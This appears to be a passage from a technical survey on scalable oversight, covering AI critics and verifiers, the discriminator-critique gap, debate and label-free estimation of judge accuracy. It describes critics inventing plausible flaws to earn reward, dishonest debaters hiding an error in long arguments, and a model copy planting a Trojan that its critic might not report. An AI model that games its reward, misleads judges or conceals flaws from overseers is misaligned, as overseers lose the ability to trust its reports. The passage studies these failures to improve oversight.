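| GPT-4o | 48% | 30% | 75% | 41% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 24% | 5% | 68% | 31% |

o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet flagged almost the same share of the medical answers, but o3-mini identified the error much more often. Claude 3.5 Sonnet flagged 96% of the flawed science solutions but identified the first error in only about half of them. It also flagged 62% of the correct solutions, so its high detection rate is due in large part to its tendency to flag most solutions, correct or not.

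These figures somewhat understate how often models gave the right reason. On the science questions, a model got no credit for naming a real error that came after the first one. Experts and models can also disagree about where an error begins. Even when OpenAI's o3 had the correct solution alongside the flawed one, it agreed with the expert about the first error only 79% of the time. The best score without the correct solution was 69%, which is closer to the practical maximum than a comparison with 100% suggests. On the medical answers, the best model identified the expert's error 80% of the time, while a single clinician did so 34% of the time.

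The hardest test used arguments that reach the right verdict for the wrong reason. For example, an argument might correctly conclude that a program has a bug but describe a bug that isn't there. The best model identified what was wrong with these arguments 40% of the time, and human programmers 26% of the time. When the argument reached the wrong verdict, the scores were 77% and 60%. Recchia and colleagues found that both models and people often missed subtle errors in arguments whose conclusion was right. They add that programmers agreed so little on these cases that some of the cases may have no clear answer.

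Someone who knows that a report has been tampered with may be lenient with a comment that calls it flawed, so whoever checks the comments should not know which reports have been tampered with.

Correct verdicts are most likely to rest on wrong reasons when there are few possible verdicts. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) found that models very rarely reached the right answer to a mathematics problem through invalid reasoning, because a wrong method seldom produces the right number. But when models had to pick the better of two responses, where a random guess is right half the time, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose correctly with a flawed critique 26% of the time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 34% and a small open model 44%. The researchers scored critiques by their similarity to human ones, so some of the "flawed" critiques may have made valid points that the human had not.

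As models improve, scoring their reasons may become more informative than scoring their verdicts. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) reports that the verdict accuracy of leading models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had levelled off, while the quality of their reasons still differed clearly.

### Rewarding a verifier for real reasons

Training a model on its verdicts alone does not reward it for finding the actual flaw. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) at DeepSeek describe encountering this when training a verifier, a model that reads a mathematical proof, lists any problems and gives a score: 1 for a complete proof, 0.5 for one with minor errors and 0 for one that is fundamentally flawed.

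At first they rewarded the verifier for matching the scores that mathematicians had given. If the expert's score is $s$ and the verifier's is $s'$, the reward is

$$R_{\text{score}} = 1 - |s' - s|$$

Suppose a proof fails at step 4 and the expert gives it 0. The verifier could object to step 9, which is correct, and also give the proof 0. It would receive the full reward of 1 even though it invented the problem. It could do this without finding the real error, by predicting that a proof of this kind will probably get a low score.

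The researchers' solution was meta-verification, in which a second model checks the first one's analysis. Mathematicians graded a set of the verifier's analyses on whether the problems they listed existed and justified the score. Shao and colleagues trained a meta-verifier on those grades and multiplied its score into the reward:

$$R = R_{\text{format}} \cdot R_{\text{score}} \cdot R_{\text{meta}}$$

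$R_{\text{format}}$ only checks that the output has the required layout. In the example, the invented problem at step 9 would get an $R_{\text{meta}}$ of 0, so the whole reward would be 0 even though the verdict was right.

With this change, the average quality of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its accuracy in predicting scores stayed the same. An evaluator who measured only verdicts would have seen no improvement. However, the meta-verifier supplied both the quality figures and the rewards, so the verifier may partly have learned to write analyses that the meta-verifier rates highly. Fresh grades from mathematicians would be better evidence.

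Shao and colleagues then used the two models to label new proofs automatically. The verifier analyses each proof several times, and the meta-verifier votes on whether the problems it reports are real. A proof gets a low score only if the vote confirms enough of the analyses that gave that score. It gets the top score if no analysis finds a genuine problem, and unclear cases go to experts or are left out. The labels for good proofs are less certain than those for flawed proofs, because they rest on failing to find a flaw rather than on confirming one. The researchers report that the automatic labels agreed well with expert judgement, and they used no human labels in the last two rounds of training.

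Later projects have adopted the idea. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) generates training data for a mathematics model with a prompt for checking whether each alleged defect exists. *OmniVerifier-M1* (2026) applies meta-verification to judging images and rewards the verifier for explanations that identify real problems.

The most useful successor for measurement is a set of 888 model-written proofs in *AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026). Experts marked every error in the proofs and noted which ones were fatal. Models that graded the proofs were scored first on their verdicts and then on whether their reasons also matched the experts'. A model did the second scoring and agreed with human graders 96.7% of the time. Its task was easier than that of DeepSeek's meta-verifier because it could see the experts' notes.

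| Model | Invalid proofs rejected | Rejected with an adequate reason |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (highest effort) | 73.3% | 55.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 70.6% | 55.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 49.0% | 39.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 37.9% | 35.0% |

The average score across the eleven models fell by 12.3 points when the scoring counted reasons, and the order of the top two changed. Claude Opus 4.8 missed most of the invalid proofs, but when it rejected one, its reason was nearly always adequate. A developer who plans to use a model as a critic might care more about how often its reasons are adequate than about its total score.

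Kong and colleagues also trained their own verifier and found that rewarding its reasons improved its verdicts. The verifier rejected 72.1% of invalid proofs, compared with 67.3% for a version trained on verdicts alone. The test had only 94 proofs, so the difference is fewer than five proofs. Shao and colleagues saw no such gain.

The final system reads each proof eight times and accepts it only if all eight readings find it correct. This raised the share of invalid proofs rejected from 77% to 85%. If the readings missed errors independently, eight of them would have rejected more than 99.9% of invalid proofs. So the readings mostly miss the same errors, and when one reading finds no error, seven more by the same model that also find none add little evidence that the proof is correct.

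### Flaws that only seem like flaws

In their interview, Filan raised an objection that applies to every method in this section. In RLHF, people reward answers that sound right, and a critic trained on which critiques people accept may likewise learn to write critiques that sound right. People who work with that critic may then get better at noticing whatever seems like a problem, and use that skill to train the next critic. Filan worries that this process could stabilize with everyone agreeing on what seems like a problem, even though much of it isn't one.

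Nothing inside such a process would reveal the mistake, because people would accept more critiques each round and models trained on their verdicts would agree with them. Inserting flaws deliberately doesn't solve the problem if the people who confirm them share the misconception. If everyone on the review team wrongly believes that missing data always ruins an analysis, they will insert missing data as a "serious flaw", confirm it and reward the critic for reporting it.

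The incentive to invent problems can be strong even when reviewers are fairly careful. Suppose a critic reads 100 reports and can find a real flaw in 40 of them. Reviewers accept 90% of its real objections and 30% of persuasive false ones. If the critic is rewarded for each accepted objection, it has an incentive to invent a persuasive one for each of the other 60 reports, because it gets no reward for staying silent. Reviewers would then accept 36 real objections and 18 false ones, so a third of the accepted objections would be false. If they accepted only 2% of false objections, about one accepted objection in 30 would be false.

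Leike agreed that the concern is valid and called it one of the key things to figure out about scalable oversight. He first replied that researchers can measure it, for example by deliberately training a model to deceive the overseers as a worst-case test. When Filan raised the concern again about inserted flaws, Leike answered that people can verify the reason the flawed version is worse. Filan suggested this might help because a model may be able to convince people that a bad answer is good, but when it convinces them that something is bad, perhaps they are usually right.

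The reply works well when the witness does not depend on anyone's impression. For example, if a bug report is false, the program will still give the right output when someone runs it, however persuasive the report is. The reply works less well when the final check is a person deciding whether an argument sounds right.

People can filter out some false critiques, as OpenAI's reviewers did when they removed many of the nonexistent bugs from their critic's drafts. But *Confirmation bias* cites a 2024 study by Khan and colleagues in which a single model argued for an answer that was wrong half the time. Judges agreed with stronger models more often, and their accuracy fell as a result. Those models defended whole answers instead of pointing out one flaw, so the result doesn't refute Leike, but it shows that persuasiveness can grow faster than people's ability to check.

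A reader has to check a critique against the answer itself, because a critique can make sense and still support a wrong verdict. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a study of AI judges in several languages, people read the judges' explanations and tried to work out which verdict each one supported. When the verdict was wrong, readers still inferred it from the explanation 87% of the time, and inferred the correct verdict only 2% of the time.

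A critique can also mislead by pointing out a real flaw that doesn't matter. In Kong and colleagues' test, GPT-5.5 rejected 95 valid proofs, and in 94 of those cases it was too strict, for example by treating a conventional omission or a harmless choice of notation as a serious error. A witness can prove that a step is missing without proving that the argument needs it. Whoever checks the review team's comments therefore has to decide separately whether the flaw exists and whether it would change the report's conclusions.

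The team can measure its exposure to Filan's problem by planting false critiques among the real ones. Someone would write convincing objections to passages the team has already verified, and the team would count how often reviewers accept them. This gives an estimate of the false acceptance rate, at least for false critiques that someone on the team can recognise.

### Errors that nobody can locate

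Some reasons are as hard to check as the answers they criticise. If a critic objects that an experiment shows little about how a model will behave elsewhere, the reviewer has to make the same difficult judgement as the author. The low scores on faulty arguments in *FindTheFlaws* suggest that checking a reason can be hard even when the work under review is a short program.

The problem is worse when an answer is wrong and nobody can say where. Barnes and Christiano call this the obfuscated argument problem in *Debate update*. While testing debates between people, they found that a dishonest debater can often build a long argument with a fatal error that is very hard to locate. Both debaters know that the conclusion is false, but neither knows which step is wrong.

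They illustrate it with RSA-2048, a very large number that a quick test shows to be composite (the product of smaller numbers), although nobody has a practical way to find its factors. The dishonest debater claims it has no prime factors, and argues:

1. There is no prime factor below some number X.
2. There is no prime factor above X.
3. Therefore there are none.

The honest debater knows that step 1 or step 2 must be false, but would have to factor the number to know which. The dishonest debater can keep splitting each claim into claims about smaller ranges, almost all of which contain no factor. The claim the judge picks to examine will therefore almost certainly be true.

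In this case the honest side also has a short proof that the quick test works, and a judge may see that a mistake in that proof would be much easier to find. Barnes and Christiano could not find such a difference in the physics questions they used for debates. To build a misleading argument, a debater picks a related claim that would be true if their answer were right and has about an even chance of being true if their answer is wrong. They argue that the claim supports their answer, then defend the claim in the same way. After several rounds, they either are defending something true or have made enough false assumptions to support almost anything. Honest arguments can be just as long and complicated, so a judge can't identify the dishonest ones by their length.

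Checking steps at random helps only if an argument is short or has many errors. If a judge checks 50 steps of a 1,000-step argument that has one false step, the judge has a 5% chance of finding it. If 100 steps are false, the chance of finding at least one of them is over 99%. Barnes and Christiano conclude that a judge can trust an argument only if it is small enough to search, or robust enough that a few errors would not overturn it. They believe many important decisions cannot be justified by either kind of argument.

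A trial with inserted flaws will never reveal this weakness, because the experimenter knows where each flaw is. Scoring by reason accuracy would even penalise an honest evaluator who correctly objects that the conclusion is wrong but can't find the faulty step. In such cases, the review team could give credit for other evidence, like an independent calculation that contradicts the report's result. The contradiction would show that either the report or the calculation is wrong, but the team would still have to find out which.

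Researchers have looked for rules of debate that avoid the problem. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes theoretical work that starts from the fact that a dishonest debater can easily give the honest one a very hard problem to solve. A theoretical guarantee would be valuable, but it would depend on how closely real models and judges match its assumptions.

### Critiques of critiques

A critique can be wrong, so someone has to check it, and that check can be wrong too. Ideally, each level is easier to judge than the one before, so that after a few levels a person can judge reliably. The chain of checks can also end with one that requires no further opinion, such as running a program.

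*Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (Wen, Lou et al., 2025) tested whether higher levels are easier. In the study, 32 graduates answered multiple-choice questions from Chinese exams. Some answered directly. Others saw two people's answers and wrote a critique before choosing their own. A third group saw the two answers and two critiques of them. On high-school mathematics, accuracy rose from 66% to 83% and then 91%. It rose at each level in all five subjects, usually without taking more time.

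Some of the gain could come from combining several people's work. To test this, Wen and colleagues compared each level with a majority vote that used the same total effort. Critiques of critiques beat a vote among ordinary critiques by at most four percentage points, or about three of the 64 questions in each subject, and in one subject they did no better. So the experiment shows that people benefit from seeing critiques, but gives little evidence that adding another level beats collecting more opinions at the level below.

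The results were less regular when people judged answers and critiques written by AI models. Going from the second level of critique to the third lowered people's accuracy in three of four settings and raised it in the other.

Models did worse than people at the same exercise. At every level, their critiques mostly failed to improve on their first answers. One of Alibaba's Qwen models chose correctly about half the time when only one of its two inputs was right. When both were wrong, it found the right answer in only 1% to 2% of cases at every level. For a similar model from Google, that figure fell from 14% at the first level to 3% at the third. If the review team's critics agree on a mistake, asking another model to review the critiques is unlikely to uncover it, so the team would do better to run the report's code or open its sources.

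## Flaws a model can detect but does not report

A critic may fail to report a serious error because it couldn't detect it. In that case the review team needs a stronger model or a different kind of check. But the critic may also have detected the error and written about something else. Better training or a better question might then get the critic to report it.

Saunders and colleagues proposed a way to tell these cases apart in the same paper that tested misleading summaries. They compare three abilities of one model:

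- **Generation (G):** how good its answers are.
- **Discrimination (D):** how well it can tell good answers from flawed ones.
- **Critique (C):** how well its written critiques let someone else tell them apart.

The difference D − C is the discriminator-critique gap. A positive gap suggests that a classifier built from the model can pick out flawed answers whose flaws the model's critiques don't mention. Saunders and colleagues trained the same model on all three tasks so that a gap could not arise from one model being more capable than another.

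### Measuring the gap with tampered answers

Leike described a simple version of the measurement to Filan:

1. Take original answers and tampered copies, each with a recorded flaw.
2. Train the model on some of the pairs to tell the two versions apart, and test it on the rest.
3. Ask the same model to write critiques of the tampered answers in the test pairs.
4. Count how often a critique names the recorded flaw.
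5. Compare the two results.

Suppose the review team tries this on its technical reports. The discriminator reads each report separately and scores how likely it is to be flawed. It scores the tampered report higher in 85% of pairs. The critiques name the inserted flaw in 55% of the tampered reports.

The gap looks like 30 points, but the two figures are on different scales. A discriminator that gave random scores would be right about half of the pairs, while a critic that raised random objections would almost never name the inserted flaw. The usual correction for guessing is

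$$\text{corrected rate} = \frac{\text{observed rate} - \text{rate by luck}}{1 - \text{rate by luck}}$$

For the discriminator, this gives (0.85 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5), or 70%. A discriminator that recognised the flaw in 70% of pairs and guessed at random on the other 30% would be right 85% of the time. The critiques stay at 55%, so the gap is 15 points. The correction also doubles the discriminator's margin of error. With 200 test pairs, the margin of error on the gap is about 12 points.

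Even then, the critic may have left out far more than 15% of the flaws that the discriminator detected. The same totals could come from these results:

| | Critique names the flaw | Critique misses it |
|---|---|---|
| Discriminator detects it | 40% | 30% |
| Discriminator misses it | 15% | 15% |

In this case the model detected 30% of the flaws without reporting them. The gap between the totals is only half as large because the critiques named another 15% of the flaws, which the discriminator missed. McAleese and colleagues observed such cases, as described earlier, when their critics caught about half of the bugs on which the discriminator was most confidently wrong. The team should therefore compare the results flaw by flaw as well as subtracting the totals.

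### Measuring the gap by picking the better answer

The 2022 paper measures the gap without tampered answers. The model writes several answers to the same question (two in the main results), and the paper compares the quality of the answer each method would pick.

G is the average quality of a single answer, and D is the average quality of the answer the discriminator prefers. For C, the model critiques each answer, a person judges whether each critique is valid and how severe the problem is, and the researchers keep the answer with the less severe problem.

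One of their quality scales is the win rate, which is how often the chosen answer beats an ordinary answer from the same model, with ties counting as half. If answers are simply right or wrong, $g$ is the share of ordinary answers that are right and $A$ is the share of chosen answers that are right, then

$$\text{win rate} = \frac{1 + A - g}{2}$$

Suppose a model is right 60% of the time. Choosing between two answers with the discriminator raises this to 75%, and choosing with critiques raises it to 70%. The win rates are then 57.5% and 55%, a gap of 2.5 points. The gap is small partly because even a perfect method of choosing would be right only 84% of the time, for a win rate of 62%. In general, the win rate for the best of $N$ answers can't exceed $1 - 1/(2N)$, or 75% for two.

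This version uses the model's natural flaws. Both answers respond to the same question, so a discriminator can't score well just by recognising hard questions. However, someone has to judge the quality of the chosen answers. Leike's version requires only a record of the inserted flaws, so it is the one the team could use on its reports.

### What the 2022 measurements found

On summaries, the discriminator did better than the critiques, and the gap stayed about the same across five models of increasing capability. Showing people eight critiques per answer helped, but the critiques still seemed to do worse than the discriminator.

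In a related test, Saunders and colleagues used their largest model as a discriminator to pick the honest summary from pairs containing one honest and one misleading summary. The discriminator did better than a method that relied on the model's own rating of its best critique, no matter how many critiques the model wrote.

Unreported flaws may not explain all of the gap on summaries. The researchers point out that a discriminator might rate a summary as poor because it recognises the style of a writer whose summaries tend to be poor, without detecting a flaw in that summary.

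The experiments also included four artificial tasks on which a program could check both answers and critiques. The gap was positive on 3-SAT, a logic puzzle in which the model must make every clause of a formula true and a critique names a false clause. It was negative, meaning that critiques did better than the discriminator, on adding six-digit numbers, putting words in alphabetical order, and answering multiple-choice questions about a passage.

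The researchers suspect that the negative gaps arose because the checking program helped the critiques. In the addition task, a critique names a wrong digit and gives the correct one. A model that is unsure about a sum can guess at a digit, and the program confirms the guess if it is right and ignores it if it is wrong. The discriminator has to make its judgement without this check.

An experimenter can remove this advantage by replacing the checker with the model's own estimate of whether its critique is valid. Saunders and colleagues expected this to put the discriminator ahead on the artificial tasks, but did not test it. The replacement made little difference on summaries. For an overseer, the checker's help is a real benefit, because people who use a critic will also check its claims.

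Larger models tended to have smaller gaps on the artificial tasks, except on the questions about a passage, where the gap rose with size. The researchers concluded that gaps depend on the task and that it is unclear whether they can be closed in general.

People on the project drew different lessons from the summary result. OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022) presents it as bad news, because models seem to have information about problems "that they can't or don't articulate". In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, Leike calls the gap "surprisingly small" and says that his team had since struggled to find a clean example of the problem, even with a code dataset built for the purpose. It still worried him that the gap did not shrink in larger models.

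A later result gives some support to that worry. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) tested seven models and found that larger size and further training made their answers much more accurate. But the models' justifications did not become more useful to raters judging whether an answer was right, and they often became less useful when the answer was wrong.

### Newer measurements

*RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) compared the verdicts and reasons twelve models gave when reviewing computer chip designs. The designs came in 114 pairs, each with a correct design and a buggy one written to the same specification, and models saw one design at a time. When models correctly called a design buggy, they named the actual defect 94% of the time.

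The exception was Llama 3.3 70B, an older model from Meta. It called 74% of the buggy designs buggy but named the defect in only 41% of them, an apparent gap of 33 points. But it also called 41% of the correct designs buggy. If it would have called 41% of the buggy designs buggy whether or not it noticed the defect, correcting for guessing lowers its detection rate to about 55% and the gap to 14 points.

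A model can also describe a flaw that its verdict misses. Mahmud asked models for a verdict and then an explanation, and in 15 responses the explanation contradicted the verdict. Google's Gemma 4, for example, called a design correct and then explained why it was buggy. When the models had to reason before giving a verdict, they got all 15 right. A team that measures discrimination by asking for an immediate verdict may therefore underestimate what the model can detect.

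Whether a model reports a flaw also depends on how the question is worded. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) asked models to find errors in chains of reasoning. With a general prompt, they detected 31% of missing steps. With a prompt that listed types of error, they detected 79%, and the false alarm rate stayed at 20%. A prompt about only missing steps raised detection to 90%, but the models also objected to half of the sound chains. The team should therefore try other prompts before concluding that its critic can't describe a flaw.

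An objection alone may be very weak evidence that a critic has found the flaw. For *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026), one of the researchers read 100 model-written reviews of flawed claims. Every review raised some concern, but only 44 identified the actual flaw.

Other researchers use a probe, a simple classifier applied to the model's internal activations. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) reports that probes predicted with 80% to 90% accuracy whether a model's arithmetic was wrong.

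In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) gave small models multi-step arithmetic problems and replaced an earlier answer with a wrong one. Given one corrupted problem and one clean one, a probe could tell which was which more than 98% of the time. It still worked on types of error not seen in training, so it had learned more than the surface signs of each type. But when asked how confident they were, the models gave nearly all their ratings at one of two extremes, and their error rate was about the same at both.

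This gap appears very large but may be overstated, because a confidence rating is a poor substitute for a critique. The models might have named the wrong step if asked to look for one. The probe also could not predict whether a model would go on to give a wrong final answer, so a model can contain information about an error without the error affecting its answer.

The cleanest comparison uses facts instead of flaws. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) asked three models about 1,700 factual questions, such as who wrote a certain book. They measured how often each method ranked a correct answer above an incorrect one, so both sides of the comparison were on the same scale. A probe did better than any method based on the models' output probabilities, by 40% on average. The advantage was 57% for Google's Gemma and 14% for Llama. For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked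 the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts.

None of these experiments repeats the 2022 measurement, because none compares a trained discriminator with critiques by the same model. Together they suggest that models often have more information than a single question elicits, and that the gap varies a lot with the model and the method of questioning.

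### Why a small gap would be reassuring

Leike told Filan that a large gap would be very worrying, because many problems would escape the overseers even though the model could detect them. He finds a small gap somewhat reassuring, and his example is a Trojan, which is hidden code that does harm when something triggers it. The argument runs as follows:

1. Training a discriminator brings out whatever the model can tell about flaws in an answer.
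2. If one copy of a model plants a Trojan, another copy can tell that it is there.
3. The gap is small, so the model's critiques mention the flaws that the discriminator detects.
4. Therefore, the other copy's critique would reveal the Trojan.

This would be a strong result if it held. The model's own copies would report on it, so the overseers could be less capable than the model, and nobody would need to know the right answers.

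Leike supports the claim about training by pointing out that training can adjust every part of the model at once, so it should find the relevant information wherever it is. As an illustration, he imagines that a single neuron indicates whether code is bad, though he notes that real models don't work this way. Each labelled example would rule out about half of the remaining candidate neurons, so about 30 examples would be enough to find the right one among a billion.

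### Where the argument can fail

McAleese and colleagues found that their discriminators' scores were not a good guide to how well critics performed, and that critics succeeded in many cases where the discriminator failed. They tentatively concluded that training a discriminator is not enough to extract everything the model knows, and left the gap between discrimination and critique to future work. If a discriminator misses half of the flaws the model could detect, that gap can be close to zero even though the model's critiques leave out many of them.

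A discriminator is also limited by the labels it is trained on. Saunders and colleagues imagine a common security hole that no human has discovered. People would label the affected code as safe, and a discriminator trained on their labels would learn to do the same. A critic might still describe the hole, and people could then confirm it, so in this case the critique is better evidence of what the model can detect.

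Traces of editing cause the opposite error, because a discriminator that relies on them scores too high and makes the gap look too large. A small gap can also be misleading, because the traces may help the critic too. Both scores will then be too high, and both may drop when the Trojan was part of the code from the start.

A second copy of a model might not detect a Trojan that the first copy planted, because the first has access to its plan while it writes the code and the second sees only the result. If the flaw is a backdoor hidden in the randomness of training, as in Leike's example, the second copy might approve the code just as a human would.

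When a model can't detect a flaw, the discriminator and the critic both miss it, and the gap is zero. A model that detects 20% of serious flaws and reports all of them has a smaller gap than one that detects 90% and reports 80%, but is a much worse critic. The team should look at both rates as well as the gap.

There is some evidence that models are worst at finding their own mistakes. *AudioProcessBench* (2026) tested critics on step-by-step reasoning about sound recordings. Most, including some of the best critics overall, did worse on their own reasoning than on other models' reasoning. Tests that use inserted flaws can miss this weakness. The models in Mahmud's study missed 28 of 504 real bugs in chip designs but only 9 of 504 that a program had inserted in the same designs.

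Even if a model detects most flaws and reports nearly all those it detects, the result applies only to the kinds of flaw tested. A model that reliably reports ordinary mistakes might still not report a Trojan planted by one of its copies, especially if the model was trying to mislead its overseers. The team could test this by training a copy to plant flaws that get past the critic, as in the worst-case tests described earlier.

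A discriminator can be useful even when nobody can explain its verdicts. If it scores a report as almost certainly flawed but the critic finds no serious flaw, the team can choose that report for one of its three-month audits. In *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach*, Leike suggests a stricter rule for work that rests on a model's unexplained intuition. The critic can object that the evidence is missing, and the overseers can reject the work for that reason alone. They would lose some good work, but they would not have to decide whether the intuition was right.

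## Estimating accuracy from agreement, prediction and challenges

Suppose the review team has no inserted flaws to test its judges against and no experts it trusts more than its own reviewers. Two reviewers, A and B, and the critic have each called the same 1,000 reports flawed or sound. Nobody knows who is right, but the team can count how often each pair of judges agrees. Under certain assumptions, those counts are enough to work out how accurate each judge is.

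Agreement between judges can be used to estimate their accuracy because judges who are often right will often agree. On yes-or-no questions, two judges who are always right always agree, while two who guess at random agree half the time. But judges can also agree because they make the same mistakes. Methods that don't use labels therefore have to make assumptions about judges' errors, and they differ mainly in those assumptions.

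### Three judges and no answer key

Assume that the judges' errors are independent, so that knowing A misjudged a report gives no clue about whether B did. Assume also that the errors are symmetric, meaning that each judge is as likely to be right about a flawed report as about a sound one. If the reviewers' accuracies are $p_A$ and $p_B$, they agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their agreement rate is

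$$a_{AB} = p_A p_B + (1-p_A)(1-p_B)$$

Doubling this and subtracting 1 gives

$$2a_{AB} - 1 = 4p_Ap_B - 2p_A - 2p_B + 1 = (2p_A - 1)(2p_B - 1)$$

The quantity $2p-1$ is a judge's advantage over guessing. It is 0 for someone who tosses a coin and 1 for someone who is always right. Each pair of judges gives one equation, so with three judges there are three equations for three unknown accuracies.

| Pair | Agreement rate | Twice the rate minus one |
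|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| A and the critic | 0.66 | 0.32 |
| B and the critic | 0.62 | 0.24 |

To isolate A, multiply the two products that include A and divide by the one that doesn't:

$$(2p_A - 1)^2 = \frac{0.48 \times 0.32}{0.24} = 0.64$$

So $2p_A - 1$ is 0.8, and A is right 90% of the time. Dividing 0.48 and 0.32 by 0.8 gives 0.6 for B and 0.4 for the critic, so they are right 80% and 70% of the time, respectively.

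The square root of 0.64 could also be −0.8, in which case the three accuracies would be 10%, 20% and 30%. Judges who are usually wrong can agree with one another exactly as often as judges who are usually right, so the team has to assume that its judges do better than guessing. The team also needs the third judge, because an agreement rate of 0.74 between A and B could mean that they are right 90% and 80% of the time, or that both are right about 85% of the time.

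The estimates are sensitive to small changes in the counts. If B and the critic had agreed on 60% of the reports instead of 62%, A's estimated accuracy would rise from 90% to about 94%. In a sample of 1,000 reports, chance alone could easily produce that two-point difference in agreement.

### When the judges share a blind spot

Shared mistakes distort the estimates much more than chance does. Suppose all three judges trust the same faulty sensor and misjudge the 20% of reports that depend on it. On the remaining reports, each judge is right 87.5% of the time, and their errors are independent. Each judge's true accuracy is then 0.8 × 0.875, or 70%.

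Any two judges agree on all the sensor reports, because both get them wrong. On the rest they agree with probability 0.875² + 0.125², or about 0.781. Their overall agreement rate is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.781, or 0.825. The formula gives each judge an advantage of √0.65, or about 0.81, and an accuracy of about 90%. The team would conclude that each judge is wrong on about 10% of reports, when the actual error rate is 30%.

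The three agreement rates can't be used to tell whether the judges share a blind spot, because three equations with three unknowns will fit them either way. A fourth judge makes the assumption testable. If that judge had the same accuracy and the same blind spot, all four would agree on 66.9% of the reports, while independent judges with the same pairwise agreement would all agree on 66.5%. The team would need roughly 2,000 reports to detect such a small difference reliably.

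The formula can also rank the judges in the wrong order. Suppose only the two reviewers have the blind spot, and the critic is right 80% of the time on every kind of report. The reviewers still agree with each other on 82.5% of the reports, but each agrees with the critic on only 62%.

| Judge | True accuracy | Estimated accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A | 70% | 90% |
| Reviewer B | 70% | 90% |
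| Critic | 80% | 65% |

The critic is the most accurate of the three judges, but the formula gives it the lowest estimated accuracy because it disagrees with the two reviewers on the reports that both reviewers get wrong. A team that relied on the formula would drop the only judge that could correct its reviewers.

*Streaming algorithms for evaluating noisy judges on unlabeled data* (2023) points to a possible warning sign that judges' errors are correlated. A judge's true accuracy on a finite set of reports is always a whole number divided by the number of reports, so it can't contain an unresolved square root. If the solution for independent judges contains one, such as √0.65 here, the errors were not exactly independent on those reports. However, the errors of truly independent judges will also be slightly correlated in almost any sample, so the warning would appear nearly every time.

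### Error rates in medicine

Medical statisticians developed these ideas long before anyone used them on AI systems. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) presents a method for estimating each observer's error rates from patient records when several observers may disagree about a patient and the true answer is unavailable. The method is an early example of latent-class estimation, in which each item has a true class that nobody observes.

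*Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings* (Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic, 2023) describes the model in its modern form. Each true class makes up some share of the items. Each rater has a table of error rates, where each row gives the probability of each verdict for one true class. For flawed and sound reports, the table amounts to a detection rate and a false alarm rate, so a rater can miss flawed reports more or less often than they wrongly flag sound ones. The model still assumes that raters err independently given the true class.

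The estimation starts from a guess about which reports are flawed, such as the majority verdict, and then alternates between two steps:

1. Treat the current guess as correct and calculate each rater's error rates from it.
2. Use those error rates to recalculate how likely each report is to be flawed, giving more weight to the more accurate raters.

The calculation repeats until the estimates stop changing. Dawid and Skene call the procedure "slow but sure". Pullin and colleagues note that it often produces error rates of exactly 0% or 100%, which are rarely plausible. Their software avoids this by starting from a weak assumption that each rater picks the right class about 60% of the time. This assumption also favours the solution in which raters are usually right over the opposite one, in which they are usually wrong.

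With only two judges, the team could use a second group of reports. Hui and Walter (1980), in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*, showed that two tests are enough if doctors apply both to two populations where the disease is not equally common. There are six unknowns: two error rates for each test and the share of people with the disease in each population. The four possible combinations of results in each population give three independent frequencies, so there are also six equations. The method assumes that each test has the same error rates in both populations and that the two tests err independently.

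Hui and Walter's example used two skin tests for tuberculosis, the Mantoux test and the newer Tine test. One population was 555 people from a school district study in the southern United States, and the other was 1,322 people from a sanatorium study in Missouri. From the test results alone, they estimated that 2.7% of the school group and 71.7% of the sanatorium group had the disease. They could check part of the result because the sanatorium study had also used both tests on 362 patients with tuberculosis proven by laboratory culture.

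| Test | Missed cases, estimated without labels | Missed cases among proven patients |
|---|---|---|
| Mantoux | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Tine | 3.1% | 3.3% |

The match is very good, though it covers only missed cases, not false alarms. Hui and Walter consider independence reasonable for tests that work in unrelated ways, such as an X-ray and a blood test. Mantoux and Tine are both skin tests, so both could miss a patient whose skin doesn't react. The culture could rule that out, unlike the test results alone.

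The review team could try the same design with reports from two AI systems, one of which makes more errors. It would have to assume that its reviewers are equally good at judging both. That is doubtful, because the better system's errors may be harder to spot.

### What contradictions prove

The team can also run a consistency check, in which an evaluator asks a single judge related questions whose correct answers must fit together and looks for contradictions. For example, the judge might give a 30% chance that two countries will sign a ceasefire by the end of June and a 20% chance that they will do so by the end of July. A ceasefire signed by the end of June also counts as signed by the end of July, so the evaluator can tell that at least one forecast is wrong without waiting for the outcome.

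*Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data*, by Platanios, Poon and colleagues, builds such constraints into a method for estimating classifiers' accuracy. Some categories are mutually exclusive, so if one classifier puts an item in one of them and a second puts it in another, at least one classifier is wrong. The method treats agreement between classifiers as evidence that they are right, an inference that again depends on how their errors are related.

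A critic's contradictions set a minimum for its error rate. Suppose the team asks the critic whether the main figure in each of 1,000 reports is too high and, in a separate conversation, whether it is too low. The critic answers yes both times for 60 of the reports. At least 60 of its 2,000 answers are therefore wrong, so its error rate is at least 3%.

Counting contradictions gives no corresponding maximum for the number of errors. A critic that always answers no never contradicts itself, even if half the figures are wrong. Training a model to avoid contradictions could make it more accurate, or just make its mistakes more consistent with each other.

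### Predicting what other models will say

Peer prediction is a way of rewarding honest answers when nobody can check them. Economists developed it for situations such as online reviews, and *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) adapted it to language models. The idea is that an honest, informative answer helps an observer predict what other informed people will say.

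Several models, called participants, answer the same question. A separate model, which may be much weaker, acts as the predictor. (The paper calls it the expert, although it may know very little about the subject.) Scoring works as follows:

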